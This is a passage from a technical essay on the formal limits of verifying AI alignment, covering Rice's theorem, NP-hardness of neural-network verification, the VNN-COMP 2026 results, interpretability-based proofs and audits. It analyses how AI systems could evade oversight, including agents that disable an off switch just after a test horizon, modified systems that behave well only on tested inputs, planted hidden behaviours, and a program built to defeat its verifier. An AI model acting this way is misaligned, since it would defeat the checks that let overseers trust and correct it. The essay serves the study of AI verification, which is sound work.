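- A program that never answers lacks P, and still lacks it after modification.
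- Some program has P and loses it.
- Programs that compute the same function still do so after both have been modified.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves P. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the modification preserves P". This property is semantic because of the third assumption, and non-trivial because it holds for the program that never answers but not for the program that loses P.

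Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that even if we know a program has P now, no algorithm can decide whether it will have P after the next modification. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, P is the property of answering every input, and the modification makes a program run forever on every input except 0. No modified program answers every input, so an algorithm can correctly return "no" every time. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether the original program has P, and the stronger conclusion assumes we already know that it does.

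The conclusion also holds for a more realistic kind of modification. Suppose a program outputs the code of its successor when it receives the input NEXT, and the modification replaces the program with that successor. We may know that the current program answers every input and never outputs the word DELETE. But the code it outputs could be almost any program, including one that outputs DELETE by joining DEL and ETE. Deciding whether every such successor is aligned is the original problem.

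Gumbau Mezquita describes this as a choice between safety and generality, since algorithms can certify lasting safety only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. But some changes are harmless however often they are repeated. If each modification adds an exclamation mark to every output, the program's function keeps changing, but a program that never outputs DELETE will still never output it. This operator does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because it never makes a program lose the property. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem but reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

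A developer might instead ask a second AI to check each modification. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. On this argument, any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that has not been certified. This holds if the supervisor must judge every possible behaviour correctly, but a supervisor that is allowed to refuse safe modifications can be much simpler, like the verifier that admits only programs with fixed replies. People can check that kind of verifier by hand.

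Gumbau Mezquita also considers supervisors that only observe a system's outputs on finitely many inputs and pass any system whose observed outputs are all acceptable. For any such supervisor, there is a series of modified systems that all pass, even though they behave well only on the inputs tested at each stage and badly on all others. The proof assumes that the test inputs can be predicted and that the supervisor never reads the code, which would reveal the different treatment of tested inputs.

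### Agents that an attacker has changed

An outsider could also control an agent's self-modification. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigible agents, which allow people to shut them down or correct them, do not interfere with the off switch, and ensure that any agents they create do the same. Nayebi's design gives these safety requirements priority over the agent's task. An attacker could overwrite the design, so Nayebi asks whether anyone can verify an arbitrary agent after an attack.

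Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent ever violates corrigibility. The proof uses an environment that does nothing and an agent that stays idle while it simulates a program, then commits a violation if the program halts. This is the construction behind `lenient`. It would also work if the environment simulated the program and sent a signal when it halted, and a very simple agent committed the violation on receiving the signal. In that case, examining the agent alone would not settle whether a violation occurs.

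Nayebi extends the result to scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In this version, the overseer may consult an oracle, such as the halting oracle described earlier. The problem remains undecidable however strong the oracle is, but the proof assumes that the agents can consult it too. An overseer with a halting oracle could still judge agents without one.

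Nayebi states that verification is decidable over a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of interactions between agent and environment. This also requires a time limit on the computation in each interaction. Otherwise an agent could simulate M for as long as necessary before its first action, and even a horizon of one action would raise the halting problem. With the time limit, a verifier can try every sequence of random choices that the agent and environment might make within the horizon.

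Nayebi also claims that a randomised algorithm can do this check quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the agent's and environment's code, and without revealing the model's weights or users' data. This is doubtful if the probability of a violation must be exactly zero. An agent could assign random truth values to the variables of a logical formula and commit a violation only if they make the formula true. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when no values make the formula true, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast randomised algorithm can determine this for every formula. Repeated sampling can quickly detect a violation that occurs in one run in a hundred, but not one that occurs in one run in 2^100.

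Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, similar to those of current red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. An agent that disables its off switch just after the horizon would correctly pass such a check. A developer who keeps the agent running would therefore have to repeat the check for each new period before it begins.

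## The cost of exact verification when everything is finite

Limits on inputs, memory and running time make alignment decidable, but deciding it can still take far too long. Complexity theory, rather than Rice's theorem, describes this difficulty. It studies how the time and memory needed to answer a question grow with the question's size. An exact verifier, one that is both sound and complete, may have to account for an enormous number of inputs and for very long individual runs.

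### Counting the inputs

Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check of 2^L inputs is hopeless for a language model, even with very short prompts. Suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that we can test 1,000 prompts a second:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | About 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | About 32,000 years |
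| 1,000 tokens | 10^5000 | About 3 × 10^4989 years |

Faster hardware would not make the last row feasible. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested 10^20 prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10^118 prompts by now.

A verifier can test many inputs at once. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds its largest output there. A verifier can therefore check one region at a time, even if the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. But the number of regions can be huge. With 100 ReLUs in a single layer, there are at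 most 5,051 regions if each input consists of two numbers, and at most about 19 trillion if it consists of ten.

### A network built from a logical formula

No known method avoids this growth for every network, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a rule is NP-complete.

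A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the question's size. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for answering it would also give one for every other question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

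A standard NP-complete problem is deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. The formula is a list of clauses such as (x1 or not x2 or x3). A clause is true if at least one of its three parts is true, and the formula is true if every clause is true. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try.

We can turn any such formula into a network with one hidden layer:

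1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause becomes a ReLU. For the clause above, it is ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
3. Each input x also contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to one half and 1 − x after that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.
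4. The output is the sum of all these terms.

No term is ever negative. The output is therefore zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, which is possible only if the formula is satisfiable. For a formula that contains only the clause above, some outputs are:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Clause term | Sum of input terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
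| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The third row shows why values between 0 and 1 don't help. Raising x1 from 0 to 0.3 lowers the clause term by 0.3 but raises the input term for x1 by 0.3. If the formula is not satisfiable and each clause has three different variables, the output is at least 1 on every input. This is because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. Fractional inputs can lower that clause's term, but the input terms add back at least as much.

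The network breaks the rule "the output must stay above one half" on some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Writing the network takes little time, since it needs one ReLU for each clause and at most two for each variable. A verifier that checked every such network in polynomial time would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

Exact verification is still difficult when the inputs are discrete, like a language model's tokens, rather than real numbers. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the input terms are always zero, so the proof needs only the clause terms.

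Violations are again easier to confirm than compliance, because running the network once on a violating input is enough to confirm the violation. No known kind of evidence for compliance is comparably short for every network. Deciding compliance is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

Like undecidability, NP-completeness applies to a whole class of cases. It describes how the worst-case running time grows with network size and doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to check. A verifier might check a given network with a million ReLUs in a second.

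### Few inputs and imprecise weights

The construction needs one input for every variable, so it shows hardness only when the number of inputs can grow. Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the time required still rises steeply with each additional input. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer, checking every region takes time roughly proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d). They prove that for any fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that deciding satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables.

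Froese and colleagues start their proof with a graph whose points have k different colours, and ask whether we can choose one point of each colour so that every two chosen points are connected. Trying every choice takes about n^k steps for a graph with n points, and under the hypothesis no method is much faster. They turn each graph into a network with one hidden layer that has a positive output for some input values exactly when such a choice exists. The number of inputs to the network is proportional to k, so a much faster verifier would answer the question about graphs faster than the hypothesis allows.

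Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even if the network has a single input, provided there is no limit on the number of layers. One number can store many truth values in its digits, and further layers can extract them. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard networks can't, in general, be dismissed as depending on exact weights that training would never produce. The paper uses smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks a case, random noise disturbs every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. The same kind of analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases.

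In the network built above from a formula, the verdict depends on whether the smallest output is 0 or at least 1. Small errors in thousands of weights could add up to more than that gap. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas in which either some assignment makes every clause true, or no assignment makes more than nine tenths of them true. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, and its largest output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that a single assignment can make true.

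With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it is not. The rule sets the limit at 190, so the noise must shift the output by at least 10 to change the verdict. Soltanalian adds noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to each weight. The paper's bounds imply that this shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, and that much larger shifts are very unlikely. Both the gap and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, and the probability that the verdict changes is at most e^(−m/8).

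If an exact verifier were fast on average over the added noise, for any network the adversary picked, it would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. However, the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Long runs

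A feed-forward network finishes quickly on any one input, so verifying it takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many inputs. A program or an agent can also run for a long time on a single input. Pérez-Acle considers programs that have a time budget of T steps and must not perform a forbidden action within it. The rule covers one run on a fixed input, so a verifier can check it by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is right about every program can't always be much faster than this.

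The proof gives the self-referential model M′ a deadline. In the DELETE example, the program is:

```
def defiant(x):
    if verifier(own_code, T) == "permitted":
        return "DELETE"
    return "OK"
```

If the verifier finishes well before T steps, the program still has time to do the opposite of the verdict, so the verifier is wrong, as it was about M′. A correct verifier must take so long that the program has no time left to act on the verdict. The program then does nothing forbidden within T steps, so "permitted" is correct.

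The program's code contains the number T but doesn't get much longer as T increases. Writing out a limit of 10^18 steps takes only 19 digits, yet the verifier must run for something like 10^18 steps to check the program. The exact bound depends on how efficiently one program can run another. On standard models of an ordinary computer, the verifier takes at least a constant fraction of T steps. This theorem doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture.

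Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers, each against programs written to make it fail, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that ran the program for the whole budget of T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that simulated the program for half the budget. The program written against the half-budget verifier performed the forbidden action three steps after the halfway point.

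In the worst case, therefore, a check before release can't take much less computation than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. A check that is faster on every program must abstain or make a mistake on some of them. But this comparison covers only one run, and a sandbox has to monitor every later run, whereas a proof that covers all inputs has to be found only once.

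Pérez-Acle also considers memory. A verifier that is right about every program with m bits of memory must use at least m bits, minus a constant that depends on the length of its code. Otherwise, the program that contradicts its verdict would fit within m bits, and the verifier would be wrong about it. Pérez-Acle says the verifier needs more memory than the programs it judges, which is slightly stronger than what the proof establishes. About 2m bits are enough, as we saw earlier, so memory is not the main obstacle.

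The obvious method also takes up to 2^m steps, which is about 2 × 10^90 for a program with only 300 bits of memory (less than 40 bytes). Pérez-Acle concludes that exact verification of such small machines takes on the order of 2^m steps, but the theorem does not show this. The defiant program must have room for the verifier's working memory. The result on memory shows that it therefore always needs more than m bits, so it is not one of these small machines.

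No one knows whether a faster method exists for those machines. Ruling out even a polynomial-time method would prove that P differs from PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ, so Pérez-Acle's conclusion that verification can be infeasible even when everything is finite is probably right.

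### Trading soundness, coverage and speed

Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (renamed *No Certificate for Alignment* in a later version) that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. A verifier is general if it passes every aligned model and its verdict covers every possible input. It is tractable if it finishes in polynomial time.

If P ≠ NP, no sound and general verifier for ReLU networks can always finish in polynomial time, because the verification problem is NP-complete. Such a verifier would give the right verdict on every network built from a formula, and so would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. If the class of models is Turing-complete, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow verifier.

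This argument already proves that the three properties can't hold together. The first version of the paper adds two more arguments. One concerns verifiers that see only finitely many outputs, and is more relevant to audits. The other assumes that two networks can compute the same function but differ in alignment because of their internals, and concludes that a sound verifier must give both the same verdict. This is a mistake, because a verifier that reads the weights can tell the networks apart, and soundness only forbids it to pass the misaligned one. The assumption about internals also contradicts the paper's main theorem, which assumes that alignment is a semantic property. The argument from NP-completeness doesn't need the assumption about internals.

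Agarwal also argues that a verifier can have any two of the properties. This is correct, although two of the paper's three examples need to change:

| Properties kept | A verifier that has them | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and generality | Checks every linear region of the network | Speed, because there may be too many regions |
| Soundness and tractability | Calculates rough bounds on the output, and abstains if they don't settle the question | Some aligned models, which it does not pass |
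| Generality and tractability | Passes every model | Any assurance that a passed model is aligned |

Agarwal suggests limiting the range of the inputs to achieve both soundness and tractability. But verifying the network built from a formula is hard even though its inputs are already limited to values between 0 and 1, and Agarwal acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the problem is NP-complete even over a bounded range. Agarwal suggests a learned score of the model's behaviour to achieve both generality and tractability. The score is fast to compute, but it might reject some aligned models, so it doesn't guarantee generality.

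The one-clause network shows how rough bounds work. Its clause term is between 0 and 1. Each of its three input terms is x − ReLU(2x − 1), where x and ReLU(2x − 1) are both between 0 and 1. If we take the largest value for whatever we add and the smallest for whatever we subtract, the output is at most 1 + 3 − 0 = 4. The true maximum is 1.5. The bound is too high because the calculation treats x and ReLU(2x − 1) as if they could vary separately, when both depend on the same input. A verifier that uses these bounds can pass the network for the rule "never above 4", but has to abstain on "never above 2", even though the network complies. The calculation covers every input and takes time proportional to the size of the network.

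Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a crude but sound rule rejects, using machines small enough to classify exactly. The rule admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, so it never admits an unsafe one. Among all machines with three states, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones. Among the 5,153,632 machines with five states, it admitted only 47.3% of the safe ones.

### Tolerating rare failures

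*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) turns a formula into a model that behaves unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The model is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, so deciding whether the model is perfectly safe is too. The reasoning is sound for any class of models that includes the ones Yao constructs, and it agrees with the older results about ReLU networks.

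Yao then claims that tolerating rare failures doesn't make verification any easier, but the proof covers only failure rates below 2^−m, where m is the number of bits in an input. There are 2^m inputs, so a model that fails on just one has a failure rate of 2^−m. A tolerance below this allows no failures, so the theorem about tolerance restates the theorem about perfect safety.

The theorem does not cover a tolerance of 10^−9 once inputs have 30 bits, because 2^−30 is about 9.3 × 10^−10. With 29 bits or fewer, there are at most 537 million inputs, and we could test them all in about six days at 1,000 a second. Yao is therefore wrong to place this tolerance, which high-stakes uses such as aviation might require, in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

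For longer inputs, it can still be hard to decide exactly whether the failure rate is above 10^−9, because a single input may change the answer. But if we can draw inputs at random, a few tens of billions are enough to distinguish a rate below 10^−9 from one above 2 × 10^−9 with high confidence. This takes a lot of computation but is feasible, and the number of samples needed doesn't increase with the length of the inputs.

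Yao presents a coNP-completeness result as one of five proofs that aligning highly capable AI is impossible. Another is meant to show that safe models have measure zero among all possible models, so a randomly chosen model has probability zero of being safe, even if we allow some failures. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe model unsafe. This is false for a model that is safe by some margin, because small enough changes leave it safe. Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear models, about 186 (0.372%) had a probability of hazard below the chosen threshold of 1%, whereas we would expect none if such models had measure zero.

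### Worst cases and typical networks

These theorems prove that a class of models contains hard cases, but they don't show how often verification is hard. Researchers construct the hard cases from formulas, graphs or the verifier's own code, not by training. A trained network could be easier to verify than the constructed ones because its structure is more regular, or harder in practice because it is much larger.

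Pérez-Acle's random programs are unlike trained models, but they give some idea of how typical cases differ from the worst case. The sample contained 200,000 programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% of them broke the safety rule. Running each program for eight steps caught every violation among the shortest programs but missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest. Running each for 128 steps caught every violation at every length. Most violations therefore appeared early, although Pérez-Acle also proves that no fixed number of steps is enough for all programs.

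Yao argues that average cases are a poor guide to advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong objective will look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on random testing alone, but such a system won't necessarily find every violation, since it faces the same search problem as the verifier. However, an attacker needs only one violation, which may be easy to find, and someone who helped to build the model may have planted one and know where it is. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that there are hidden behaviours of this kind that no efficient test can find.

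A developer who wants a verifiable model has an easier task than a verifier who must handle any model, because the developer can choose a smaller network, a narrower range of inputs or a weaker rule, and can retrain the model if the verifier abstains. Worst-case theorems don't determine how large a trained network can be before these methods stop working, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

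## What formal verifiers have achieved in experiments

Researchers have built programs that verify properties of trained neural networks, and they compare these verifiers every year on shared sets of questions. The best verifiers now settle most of these questions, including some about a network with 138 million parameters. But the questions are much narrower than whether a model is aligned, and none concerns a large language model.

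### How a network verifier works

A network verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same label when every pixel may change by a small amount. Most modern verifiers work like this:

1. Search for a counterexample. Start from an input in the set and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the condition. If the condition breaks, return that input.
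2. Otherwise, go through the network layer by layer and calculate a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take. If the range for the output meets the condition, return "holds".
3. If the range is too wide to settle the question, choose a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, and treat the two cases separately. The ReLU is a linear function in each case, so the ranges become narrower. Repeat step 2 for each case.
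4. Stop when every case has a proof, when a counterexample turns up, or when time runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called branch and bound. Splitting on k ReLUs can produce 2^k cases, so the worst-case running time is still exponential, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

The one-clause network from the discussion of rough bounds shows how much each step helps. Its three inputs are each between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) plus x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.6.

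- **Separate ranges.** Treating x and ReLU(2x − 1) as if they varied separately gives an upper bound of 4.
- **Lines.** ReLU(z) is never below z/2, so each input term is at most x − (2x − 1)/2 = 1/2. The clause term is at most 1, which gives a bound of 2.5.
- **One split.** If x2 − x1 − x3 is zero or negative, the clause term is zero and the output is at most 1.5. If it is positive, the clause term equals x2 − x1 − x3. Then x1 and x3 cancel, and the output is at most 2x2 − ReLU(2x2 − 1), which is never more than 1.

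The output therefore never exceeds 1.5, and the verifier returns "holds" after one split. Verifiers can also choose the slopes of the lines instead of always using one half. In this example, the best slopes lower the bound from 2.5 to 2 before any split. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on such approximations can be far too pessimistic but work well in practice.

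### Results of the 2026 competition

The main comparison of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

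The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits settled 1,551 (46%).

The winner's results varied between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier must show | Settled |
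|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate is valid in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
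| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |

When researchers first posed verification questions about the collision-avoidance networks, some took days to answer and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but the winner left 77 of the 200 questions about them unanswered. One likely reason is that attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and lines approximate such products less closely than they approximate a ReLU. The questions about VGG-16 are also easier than its size suggests, since some of them allow only one pixel to change.

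The competition also included 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, using a construction much like the one that proves NP-completeness. Four tools settled all 100, but random formulas of this size are also easy for dedicated solvers.

Other networks are harder to verify. Before the competition, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) unresolved. For one pair of classifiers trained on the same task, it left 14.3% of cases unresolved for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one.

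The overall figure of 94% doesn't measure the share of real networks that a verifier could handle. Participants voted on which sets of questions to include in the main track and could adjust their tools to each set, but some contributors removed questions that a basic method could already answer. The totals also don't measure annual progress, because the sets change from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a main track with 16 sets, while the 2026 track had 24.

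### Wrong verdicts

Like the proof checker Lean, network verifiers can have errors in their own code. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, and its developer blames at least some of them on a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, the winner one and Vibecheck none. Ladner and colleagues count false proofs and faulty counterexamples together, although only a false proof would make a verifier unsound.

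A false proof may also go unnoticed. For most questions nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer questions, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties and received full marks, although the next best tool proved only 123. The people who prepared these questions had removed almost every image with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method, but it had 10 incorrect results on other sets, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

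One set of 60 questions addresses this problem by including networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search is unlikely to find. On this set, NeuralSAT gave eight answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. In the longer term, the organisers want every finding that a property holds to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the program that actually runs if an output is very close to the limit.

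### The distance to language models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

The properties differ even more than the sizes. Most of the image questions concern small changes to one image, so a proof for that image gives no guarantee about any other image. "Never outputs DELETE" covers every possible prompt and text that the model generates one token at a time, with each token affecting the next, whereas the image questions concern a single forward pass. The controller certificates cover every state within fixed limits, but a state consists of at most six numbers.

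The competition questions closest to language involve two small classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then takes the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The winner settled all 1,080 of these questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

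These verdicts provide little information about the language model that produces the 30 numbers, because the verifier never examines it. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another approach is to work out how a particular network produces its answers and use that explanation to shorten the proof. This relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms networks learn. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a level of performance the network is guaranteed to reach.

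Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers with one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied the weights and found that the models' attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its value. The models then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses these facts to check only lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst possible order. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the weights with simpler approximations.

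| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations | Growth with the number of possible values v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 99.92% | 2^47, about 141 trillion | v^5 |
| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25, about 34 million | v^3 |
| Also approximates the weights | 70.2% | 2^21, about 2 million | v^2 |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than testing every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The gap in operations grows with the length of the list. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas, going from four numbers to five would make exhaustive testing take about 80 times as long, but the middle proof only about 1.6 times as long.

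The shortest proofs give much weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Even if the unexplained parts of a network look like harmless noise, a proof must allow for the most damaging combination of that noise unless it is known how the noise in different parts combines. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

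These proofs also guarantee only average accuracy, whereas an alignment property requires a judge function J to accept the output on every input. An accuracy of 99.92% still means about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so a typical model in this experiment does not always output the largest number.

The transformers in the first experiment had only attention, but later work extended the method to multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers also contain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how an MLP with ReLUs works in models trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Earlier explanations of these models had treated the MLP as a black box.

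*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts to produce such proofs automatically for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a real but tiny language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The explanation comes from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. The proof compares the model's activity with the crosscoder's description, one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the errors from the layer before and adds an error of its own. If each layer could double the error, an early error could grow 1,024-fold over ten layers.

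In practice, the errors are so large that the final bound for the whole model is uninformative, although the bounds for single MLP layers are useful. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. This may make better bounds possible, but according to the paper, the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

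### Random programs

Pérez-Acle's simulations instead measure how soon violations appear in programs that nobody designed to hide them. An eight-step test missed many of the unsafe programs among the longest random ones, but a 128-step test missed none. A 16-step test missed at most 2.9% of the unsafe programs at any program length, a 32-step test at most 0.2%, and a 64-step test only two programs in total.

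Violations came later in longer programs. Among unsafe programs with four instructions, 99% had broken the rule by step 3. Among those with 24 instructions, it took until step 21 for 99% to break it.

Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every violation of the safety rule appeared by step 6. Sound methods, which could return no answer, classified 98.2% of these programs, all correctly.

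Longer tests did not help in the same way with the confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same report whichever secret memo it receives. Even with tests of 4,096 steps, some compliant programs failed. Each of these programs publishes the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other, so the program appears to break the rule.

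The programs written to defeat a verifier were only a few hundred characters long, but they fooled every verifier that used less than the full time budget.

The results for random programs are weak evidence about trained models. The programs had at most 24 instructions, chosen uniformly, whereas training adjusts millions or billions of numbers together to achieve a goal. Pérez-Acle warns that other ways of choosing programs would give different error rates, and that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave. The error rates also leave out programs whose correct classification is unknown, which may be among the hardest to judge. The safety test runs each program on a single input, so it measures how long a violation takes to appear but not how hard it is to find an input that triggers one. Finding that input is usually the harder problem for a language model, which produces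 each answer in a limited time but accepts an enormous number of prompts.

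## What audits of trained models show

Auditors of trained models usually claim much less than Rice's theorem rules out. They examine one model, by testing it, studying its internals, or both, and report what they found. The theorem contradicts them only if they also claim that their method would give the right answer for any program they might receive.

An auditor might make any of these claims about the DELETE rule, on the lenient reading:

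| Claim | Do the undecidability results rule it out? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Our method gives the right verdict on every program | Yes | Nothing |
| Our method passes every compliant program and no others, though it may run forever on the others | Yes | Nothing |
| Our method gives the right verdict on every model up to a certain size, with a fixed maximum input and running time | No | An exact verifier, if it is fast enough |
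| This model never outputs DELETE | No | A proof about this model |
| This model can output DELETE | No | One prompt that makes it do so |
| This model outputs DELETE on fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind | No | Tests on a random sample of those requests |
| We searched for hidden objectives and found none | No | A record of the search |

If a company runs the same automated audit on every model, and the audit always returns "pass" or "fail", then the audit is a verifier in the theorem's sense and must be wrong about some program. But that program may be nothing like the models the company receives, and the theorem doesn't give an error rate for those models.

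The last claim in the table could be true of any model, aligned or not. It is evidence of alignment only if the search would probably have found a hidden objective had there been one. Computability theory can't settle how likely that is, so researchers have to measure it.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose testers draw 10,000 requests at random from those a model receives in use, and the model handles all of them acceptably. If its failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

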